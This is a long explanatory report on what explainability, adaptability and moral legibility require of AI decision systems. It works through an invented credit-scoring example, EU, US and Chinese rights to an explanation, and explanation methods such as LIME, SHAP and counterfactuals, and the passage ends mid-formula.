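# Explainability, adaptability and moral legibility in AI systems: what each requires and how it can be tested

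## What do the three requirements mean?

People ask for explainability, adaptability and moral legibility in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially those that help decide who gets a loan, a job, a home or medical treatment. A system is explainable if someone can give a true and understandable account of how it reached an output. It is adaptable if it performs well when conditions, tasks or users' needs change. It is morally legible if the people its decisions affect can see, check and dispute the grounds for those decisions. Engineers and standards bodies have written a great deal about explainability. "Adaptability" has several unrelated meanings. "Moral legibility" has no settled meaning, so the definition given here is provisional.

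### A refused credit application

An invented example helps distinguish the three requirements. A lender uses a scoring system that starts every applicant at 60 points and approves anyone who scores at least 50. The system deducts 8 points for missed payments, 4 for a postcode the lender has flagged as risky, and 20 in total if both apply, which is more than the two separate deductions combined. An applicant with both therefore scores 40, and the lender refuses the loan.

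The company that developed the system and put it on the market is the provider. The lender, which uses it to decide on applications, is the deployer. The applicant is an affected person, meaning someone an output is about or has consequences for, whether or not they use the system.

### Why a model's reasons are hard to read

The lender's scale can be described in full in one paragraph, but most current AI systems rely on a trained model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many past cases, compares its outputs with what happened, and adjusts the parameters to bring the two closer together. For credit, the cases would be old loans and the result would be whether the borrower repaid. Developers don't have to specify that missed payments matter. If missed payments help to predict default, training adjusts the parameters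 to reflect that, along with anything else in the data that helps.

Some models are still readable after training. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an algorithm that recommends rejecting a rental applicant. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. An analyst can put the applicant's details into the equation, see that the probability falls below the cut-off, and see that the missing rental history contributed most.

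Deep neural networks are much harder to analyse in this way. They pass inputs through many layers of calculation, and large language models have billions of parameters whose effects depend on one another. An engineer could print out every parameter without finding anything an applicant would recognise as a reason. In *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the British public sector, Leslie (2019) attributes the difficulty to correlations across too many dimensions for human reasoning to interpret. Language models can also write out reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. But this text is itself an output of the model, and showing that it matches the computation behind the answer requires separate evidence.

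*Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) lists secrecy and lack of technical knowledge as obstacles alongside complexity. Owners withhold information to protect their intellectual property or to stop people gaming the system, and most people could not follow the technical details anyway. Each obstacle needs a different remedy. The lender could end the secrecy about its scale by publishing it, and a plainly worded letter would help an applicant who cannot read an equation, but neither step would make a deep network intelligible to its own developers.

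### Explainability and its neighbours

*Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It adopts explainability as the umbrella term and defines it as a property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.

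NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, distinguishes explainability from transparency and interpretability. Transparency concerns what happened in the system. Explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying the system's operation and how it made a decision. Interpretability concerns the meaning of the system's output, given the purpose its designers built it for, which includes why it made a decision and what that decision means to the user.

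Broniatowski illustrates the difference between mechanism and meaning with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs to go to a mechanic. Drawing on experimental psychology, Broniatowski argues that people form both detailed and rough mental pictures at the same time, and prefer to base decisions on the roughest one that still makes a meaningful distinction. A developer fixing a fault needs the detail, but most drivers don't.

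A person affected by a decision may need more than its mechanism and meaning. In the rental case, the interpretation is that the applicant looked risky because they had no rental history, and that the solution is to establish one. This advice is useful, but it takes the landlord's criterion for granted. Someone who has just left their parents' home might ask whether a missing history is a fair ground for refusal. Answering them requires a justification, which gives reasons why the decision was right or permissible rather than the causes that produced it.

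A decision can have an accurate explanation without a good justification, or the reverse. The lender could describe its postcode deduction exactly and still have no good reason for making it. It could also have good reasons to refuse somebody whom the system in fact rejected because of a clerical error. Leslie lists "unexplainable" and "unjustifiable" outcomes under one heading in a table of harms, but an organisation could make its outcomes explainable without making them justifiable. Philosophers disagree about which of the two, if either, affected people are entitled to.

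Transparency is the availability of information about a system, such as its purpose, data, limits and use. A system can be transparent even if no one can explain its individual outputs. For example, a lender could publish its error rates and data sources without knowing why its model turned down a particular person. NIST points out that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair. Hayes and colleagues also distinguish transparency from openness, since an organisation can release large numbers of documents that its audience cannot use.

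Computer scientists often use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently from NIST. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of decisions about who should receive a kidney, calls a model interpretable if people can understand its decision process as it stands, and reserves explainability for accounts produced afterwards. By those definitions, the lender's 60-point scale would be interpretable, while a neural network with a second model to explain it would only be explainable. Researchers who study the internal computation of neural networks also call their work interpretability, although NIST puts mechanisms under explainability. Interpretability in its broad sense covers all of this, as the study of what a model's workings and outputs mean, including research on its internal computation. NIST's definitions may also change, since the agency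 says on the website for its *AI Risk Management Framework* that it is revising version 1.0.

### What a complete requirement names

The requirement "The system shall be explainable" is too vague to check as written. According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a system is explainable only with respect to a particular thing that needs explaining, for a particular group of people, and by some means that can produce the explanation in practice, not just in theory. The means can be the system itself, another system or a human expert.

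*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) adds the context of use and breaks the requirement into smaller ones. A good explanation must be correct and must measurably help any representative of the target group understand the matter. To be correct, it must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context. This is feasible for the lender's scale, but developers of a large trained network would struggle to do it because they rarely have such a model of what the network computes.

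A requirement is complete when it names a property, the people it serves and a test. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) give an example of an incomplete one in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They built a tool that uses a language model to help engineers write explainability requirements, and asked 18 software developers to rate the results. Among the requirements written with the tool, the one developers found least helpful for implementation called for explanations inside a mathematics app to make its interface easier to understand. It did not specify which parts of the interface caused trouble, when the explanations should appear, or how to check whether they worked.

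Obaidi and colleagues asked 20 practitioners which qualities matter most in such a requirement, and correctness was among the most frequent choices. But they left correctness out of their drafting guideline, because drafters cannot tell from the text alone whether a requirement meets a real need and have to ask the people concerned.

Those people want different things. ISO/IEC mentions developers who look for bugs, users who must decide how far to rely on a system, and service providers who must show that they comply with the law. It also lists the "AI subject", roughly the affected person, as a stakeholder. Complete explainability requirements for the lender's system might look like the following (the thresholds are invented).

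| People served | Purpose | Property and test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and fix faults | The log of every test case shows all deductions, and they add up to the score. |
| Deployer | Decide how far to rely on the score | After seeing explanations, loan officers correctly predict the system's decision in 9 of 10 new cases. |
| Regulator | Check compliance | An auditor reruns a random sample of refusals and finds that the stated reasons match the deductions. |
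| Affected person | Understand and challenge a refusal | In a trial, 9 of 10 refused applicants can name the records that lowered their score and say how to dispute them. |

The auditor's test measures faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, regardless of how convincing it sounds. The loan officers' test measures simulatability, or how well people can predict a system's outputs after seeing its explanations. A system could do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, an exact printout of a neural network's calculations would be faithful but wouldn't help loan officers predict the network's outputs.

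### Three senses of adaptability

Explaining a confusing feature is not always the best response to the confusion. Obaidi and colleagues count a change to the system itself as one way of meeting a need for explanation, since the question may disappear with the feature that prompted it. A system that people can change in this way is adaptable in one sense of the word, but there are others:

- The system learns, so that its behaviour changes as it meets new data.
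- People can change the system, for instance by retraining it, correcting a rule or replacing a part.
- The system fits local needs and norms, such as the language, customs and law of the place where a deployer uses it.

A system can have any one of these without the others. The lender's scale doesn't learn, but a clerk could change it in a minute. A model that updates itself every night may not fit anyone's local norms.

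Much of the interest in adaptability comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train a system and the data it receives in use. A credit model trained on data from years of steady employment may misjudge applicants in a recession. Learning from new data can help, but NIST warns that some risks may increase "as AI systems adapt and evolve". Broniatowski groups explainability with flexibility and other qualities that engineers call "ilities". Engineers have long used one such word for several concepts and several words for the same concept, which makes these qualities hard to measure in a standard way. Anyone measuring adaptability therefore has to state first which sense of the word they are using.

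### A working definition of moral legibility

Under the working definition, a decision is morally legible when an affected person can learn which morally relevant considerations shaped it, can check that the account is true, and can judge and dispute it. A decision can be morally legible even if the system has no moral views, because the considerations may have entered through the provider's choice of data or the lender's choice of cut-off. This meaning differs from the existing technical use of "legible". ISO/IEC has a heading for "legible models" among its inherently interpretable components, with no reference to morals.

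The closest published idea to moral legibility is the "moral transparency" of Hayes and colleagues. Something is morally transparent to an audience when they can get enough relevant and understandable information about it to say how it supports or conflicts with relevant values and goals. In one of their examples, a loan applicant asks for the reason behind a credit score in order to contest it.

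Hayes and colleagues accept that the audience may sometimes be a confidential auditor, and that an opaque algorithm can be tolerable if somebody can demonstrate that it will do no harm where an organisation uses it. Their reasons include that disclosure can reveal personal data or let competitors copy a model. The working definition is stricter. An auditor's private approval would not make a decision morally legible, because the refused applicant would still be unable to judge it. Meeting this definition will sometimes conflict with protecting privacy and trade secrets.

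Each part of it guards against a different failure. A lender might disclose that it considers postcodes but offer no way to find out whether the postcode affected the decision on a particular application. It might explain the decision truthfully but in terms the applicant cannot assess. Or the applicant might understand the decision fully but have nobody to complain to. This last failure is a lack of contestability, which is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered.

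### What the refused applicant would need to know

Explainability requires that the applicant with 40 points can learn how the system got from 60 to 40 and where the cut-off lies. US rules already require lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. A letter that named missed payments and the postcode would be accurate, but it would not show how much each one mattered, which is not obvious when the two together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate deductions. A feature attribution would divide the 20 points between them. A counterfactual explanation would state what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan. The applicant may care most about recourse, meaning steps that would lead to a better decision from the same system. Paying on time from now on might be one such step, but moving house to change the postcode would be a lot to ask.

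Adaptability concerns whether the postcode flag is based on recent data and whether the system will revise it if the neighbourhood changes. It also concerns whether the lender can remove the flag if it turns out to be wrong, and whether a scale that may have worked in one region suits this applicant's region.

Under moral legibility, the applicant would ask why an address should count against anyone, and why it should count so much more against someone who has also missed payments. The lender may have a defensible answer, or it may never have considered the question. In both cases, the applicant needs a way to check that the stated reasons were the real ones, and someone at the lender with the authority to change the decision.

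## What explanation does the law give an affected person a right to?

European Union law gives people several rights to an explanation of an automated decision. Which one a person can use depends on how far a human took part, what the decision was about and what kind of software produced the output. The oldest is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 adds a right for people affected by certain high-risk systems, and a directive on consumer credit includes one for loans. The United States and China take different approaches.

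### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or on consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who calls this a version of "algorithmic due process".

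Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask a controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

Neither article contains the word "explanation", which appears only in Recital 71, part of the introductory text that guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR gave people a right to a general description of how a system works, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. Other scholars replied that information about the logic could hardly be meaningful without such an explanation. The debate continued until a dispute over a phone contract reached the EU's highest court.

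### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), is the most detailed account so far of what Article 15(1)(h) requires. An Austrian mobile operator had refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month contract with a customer, CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

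Dun & Bradstreet told CK a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had produced the score. The city of Vienna had to enforce that decision but declined because it thought the company had already done enough, although the company had sent her nothing new. CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive.

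The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data would receive the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court had reason to want such a check, because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her because of her actual profile.

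The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced for them. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach that result. The judges based this reading partly on a comparison of language versions of the GDPR. In Czech and Polish, for example, the words that correspond to "logic" translate as "procedure" and "principles". The judges also relied on the purpose of the right, since people who don't understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively contest it.

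Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A controller that uses a complicated model must still explain which personal data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the controller used those data.

The lender in the credit example could write its whole scale as an equation:

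score = 60 − 8*m* − 4*p* − 8*mp*

Here *m* is 1 if the applicant has missed payments and *p* is 1 if the lender has flagged the postcode; each is 0 otherwise. The equation is short and correct, but many applicants wouldn't see that its last term is an extra penalty for having both missed payments and a flagged postcode. Explaining this in a sentence would come closer to what the court described.

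The CJEU also suggested that it might be enough for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it left the Vienna court to decide. In the case of the refused loan applicant, the lender would say that the score would have been 56 without the missed payments, or 52 with an unflagged postcode, and that either change would have been enough for approval. This is useful to the applicant, but it doesn't show what would happen if other details changed at the same time. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations, proves mathematically that such a statement can be uninformative unless it holds across some range of similar cases.

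The CJEU gave her less help with checking than the expert had proposed. It did not adopt the expert's list or give people a general right to other applicants' scores for comparison. But the words "actually applied" rule out an invented account, and the company must explain why the actual profile differed from the result it gave her. She can also use the general right of access to check that her personal data are correct.

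### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the rest of the information was protected as a trade secret. Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access when disclosure would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

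This prevents companies from deciding for themselves what to keep secret. But somebody in CK's position may still have to rely on an official's assurance about the part she cannot see, much as she would with the confidential auditor whom Hayes and colleagues are willing to accept. The process is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, which the court in Vienna then had to apply.

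### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act separates the provider's duties from the deployer's. Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* sets out, the instructions for use must cover, where applicable, the technical features relevant to explaining the output and whatever else deployers need to interpret it. Article 13 doesn't prescribe a technical method. European standards bodies are drafting standards, and providers that follow them will be presumed to comply.

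Article 13 gives the refused applicant nothing directly. Article 86 does, and the duty falls on the deployer. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right depends on these conditions:

- The deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
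- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. If a loan officer considers the system's score and then refuses the loan, Article 86 can apply even though Article 22 of the GDPR might not.

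Annex III covers uses such as recruitment, education, credit and access to public benefits. Article 86 excludes point 2 of the annex, which concerns safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These systems mostly control equipment, but one could cause a household to lose its heating, and the household would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

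The lender's scale might fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system is an AI system, since the legal definition requires the system to infer how to generate its outputs. If people wrote all of the scale's rules, it probably doesn't do that. A trained credit model would much more clearly qualify as an AI system. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the draft treats assessing creditworthiness and calculating a credit score as separate uses, and that a system intended for either can be high-risk. The GDPR applies to hand-written rules as well as to AI systems.

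Even when a lender uses a trained model, credit applicants may have to rely on another law, because Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not provide the right elsewhere. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that credit scoring therefore falls under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive instead, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The words "to the extent" leave some room to argue that applicants keep any right that only Article 86 provides,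 such as an explanation of the AI system's role in the wider procedure.

### When does Article 86 apply?

In July 2026 an EU regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to give organisations more time to prepare for the high-risk rules. The Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026, but the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Those sections include Article 13 and Article 6(2), the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has no later date of its own.

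The law can be read in two ways. On one reading, Annex III already identifies the systems Article 86 covers, so people have had the right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. On the other, no system is high-risk under Annex III until Article 6(2) applies, so Article 86 would cover no systems before December 2027.

General descriptions of the Omnibus give some support to the earlier date. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, notes that the amendments don't change the dates of obligations they don't specifically address. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows the general date as unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates.

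Official statements suggest the later date, though they concern the high-risk rules more broadly. The European Commission's draft guidelines say that Article 6(2) "and the corresponding obligations" will apply from 2 December 2027, but they don't list those obligations or mention Article 86. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the whole legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed. The closest comparison is the duty to report serious incidents involving Annex III systems, which is also in Chapter IX. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says this duty starts in December 2027. If it is postponed along with the classification rule, Article 86 might be too, but a duty to report incidents to authorities differs from a right held by individuals. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give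 an authoritative answer.

The earlier reading would still leave practical problems. Until December 2027, providers don't have to supply the information that Article 13 requires, so a deployer may struggle to explain the system's role. Until then, deployers also don't have to tell people that they are using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, so many people wouldn't know that there was a system to ask about.

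The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor had raised concerns in a joint statement before lawmakers agreed the delay. They supported simpler rules but insisted that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Pingen reports in the legal journal *eucrim* that they also invited lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, including transparency.

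The Commission's draft, which predates the final amendments, describes an exemption for high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, from June 2026, noted that systems launched between 2 August 2026 and December 2027 would not be exempt. If the exemption works as described, some people will have no claim under Article 86 even after the high-risk rules take effect, because the deployer uses an older system.

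### The United States and China

US credit law gives applicants the same right to reasons whether or not a decision was automated. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets the applicant obtain a free copy and dispute errors in it.

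California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology are closer to the GDPR. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these provisions. Consumers will be able to ask for the system's logic and how the business used its output to reach a decision about them. They will also be able to opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They exempt much of the data that lenders handle under federal financial privacy law, so a refused borrower may learn more from the federal notice.

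Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, went further. It required deployers of high-risk systems to tell affected people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how far the system contributed to it. It also required deployers to let them correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 after pressure to rewrite it, so the duties now in force may differ from the 2024 text.

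China's Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 2021. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, Article 24 allows them to demand an explanation from the organisation and to refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The law doesn't specify what the explanation must contain. India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and of the processing, but not to any information about a decision, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

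### Can the person understand, check and challenge the decision?

Each of these rules implies a test of whether an explanation is adequate. For the GDPR, the test would be whether refused applicants can name the data the lender used, describe how those data affected the result and find grounds to dispute the result if it is wrong. The test for a US notice would be simpler. An auditor would compare the stated reasons with the factors that lowered the score most.

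| Rule | Understand | Check | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied | Access to one's own data; an authority or court can examine trade secrets | Human intervention and a right to contest |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No specific means | No right to a new decision; Article 85 allows complaints about breaches of the Act |
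| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Logic, risks, significance and effects | GDPR access rights | Review of the assessment and decision |
| US credit notices | Principal reasons, without how or why | Free copy of any credit report used | Correction of errors in the report |
| California's regulations | Logic and use of the output | Access to one's own data, with exemptions | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions |
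| China, Article 24 | An explanation with unspecified content | Access to one's own data | Refusal of solely automated decisions |

The right to an explanation is weakest when it comes to checking whether the explanation is accurate. People can usually find out whether a lender has their payment history wrong, but they are much less likely to find out whether the lender's stated reasons were the ones that most affected their score, unless a regulator or court investigates.

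### Are the rights too narrow or too vague?

The GDPR's restriction to "solely" automated decisions has long been criticised, and *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* uses it to illustrate the limits of the right. An organisation could put an employee at the end of the process and argue that Article 22 no longer applies. European data protection authorities partly addressed this objection in 2018 by stating in guidelines that token human involvement doesn't count. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 and the Consumer Credit Directive extend protection to more decisions that involve a human. A gap remains for decisions outside Annex III and consumer credit in which a person seriously considers an automated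 recommendation among other evidence.

The opposite complaint is that words like "meaningful" give organisations too little guidance. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, calls for official guidelines on Article 86. BEUC wants explanations to cover the system's purpose, the specific data it used and how these led to the outcome. It also wants deployers to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and anyone who refuses a request to give reasons within a short, fixed time. People could then use what they learn to complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. If guidelines don't work, BEUC suggests that lawmakers consider clarifying the Act itself.

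Leaving the wording open is defensible, because an explanation that suits a points scale won't suit a neural network, and a fixed list could encourage companies to send every applicant the same form. The CJEU has also used the purpose of a vague term in the GDPR to interpret it, requiring an explanation good enough to help someone contest a decision. BEUC argues that the same approach applies to Article 86, partly because both laws use the word "meaningful". This is plausible, but Article 86 contains no right to contest the decision, and it refers to the "main elements" of a decision rather than the logic involved, so a court could reasonably expect less detail than under the GDPR.

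Górski argues that the law is likely to produce explanations of little use to consumers, who may learn only that a black box was involved, or receive formulas and weights they cannot connect to their own situation. Górski calls this "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply formally without helping anyone, and proposes reading the right to an explanation as including a legal justification. The CJEU's "procedure and principles" don't clearly require a justification, since a lender can describe the principles it applied without defending them.

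The difference could decide the case of the applicant with the flagged postcode. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base creditworthiness assessments on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The applicant would learn from an explanation that the postcode lowered their score. On Górski's reading, the lender would also have to show why a postcode counts as one of those circumstances.

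## How do methods for explaining a single decision work, and where do they fail?

The laws that entitle people to an explanation don't prescribe a technique, so lenders and providers must choose one. They have four main options: use a model simple enough to read, fit a simple model around one case, divide the result among the inputs, or state what would have changed the decision. The best-known versions date from 2016 to 2018, and much of the later research has examined their limits.

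The lender's scale is already readable, so nobody needs the other methods to explain it. But it is useful for testing them, because anyone can compare their results with the full rule.

### Models that people can read directly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation that matched a complex model in every case could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a refused applicant cannot tell which group they are in.

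An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model can use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

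Rudin calls it a myth that complex models are more accurate on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as payment records. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

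An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Searching every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Similar searches can produce points scales like the lender's.

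Rudin acknowledges that readable models take more expertise to build and that companies would struggle to charge for a rule list anyone can copy. The case for readable models is also weaker for images, where deep networks have large advantages and it is harder to say what "readable" means. Rudin proposes that an organisation introducing an unreadable model would have to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task, which would avoid much of this disagreement.

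A readable model may still be unfair. The Broward County list predicts an arrest whenever the defendant is a young man. But a defendant can see that rule and object to it, which is much harder when the formula is secret and has 130 factors.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

A lender that already has an unreadable model can try to describe how it behaves near one applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known way of doing this, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME). It works like this:

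1. Make many altered copies of the case by removing some of its features at random.
2. Run the original model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give more weight to copies that are more like the original case.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features. Its weights are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

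The sum runs over the altered copies z. The original model is *f*, π(z) is the weight for similarity, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The refused applicant's two records allow four combinations, with scores of 60 (neither), 52 (missed payments only), 56 (flagged postcode only) and 40 (both). If all four have equal weight, the best fit deducts 12 points for missed payments and 8 for the postcode. If the combination least like the applicant, a clean record, has almost no weight, the deductions become 16 and 12, which are the points the applicant would regain if only that one record changed. The user has to set the width of the neighbourhood, and that choice affects the answer.

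LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

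A simple weighted sum may not describe a model whose behaviour changes sharply even for inputs close to the case being explained. Random sampling is another problem, because a second run on the same case can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

### Dividing the lost points

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The value for input *i* is

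φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than *i*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before *i*. The second is the change in the output when *i* is added to S. The result is the average change in the output from adding *i*, taken over every order in which the inputs can be added one at a time.

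With two records there are only two orders:

| Order | Missed payments | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments first | 60 to 52: −8 | 52 to 40: −12 |
| Postcode first | 56 to 40: −16 | 60 to 56: −4 |
| Average | −12 | −8 |

The averages add up to the 20 points the applicant lost. The extra 8-point penalty for having both records falls equally on each.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for SHAP is that no other way of adding up contributions has all of these properties:

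- The contributions add up to the output being explained.
- An input that is missing from the case receives no credit.
- If a model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before, its credit doesn't fall.

They also show that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights.

The solution is unique only after somebody has decided what the model would output without a given input. The table above compares the applicant with someone who has a clean record, but SHAP software usually compares a case with a sample of other cases. Suppose that half of all applicants have missed payments, a quarter live in flagged postcodes, and the two are unrelated. The average score is then 54, so the applicant is 14 points below it. The Shapley values become −6.5 for missed payments and −7.5 for the postcode. The postcode is now the more important reason,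 although the scale hasn't changed.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that this choice substantially affects attributions in general. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of SHAP variants, reports that their faithfulness also varies with it.

Calculating the values exactly requires covering every combination of inputs, which is more than a million for a model with 20 inputs, so software usually estimates them from a sample. Many of these estimates assume that the inputs are unrelated. When the inputs are related, the software may run the model on applicants who could hardly exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

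### What would have changed the decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals. In their example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. The applicant doesn't need to understand the model, and the company doesn't need to reveal how it works.

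To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered set of data x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's real data are x, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises a result that misses the target. The second, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real ones. In practice, the computer solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ until the output is close enough to the target. Unlike training, this search adjusts the data and leaves the model unchanged.

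Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

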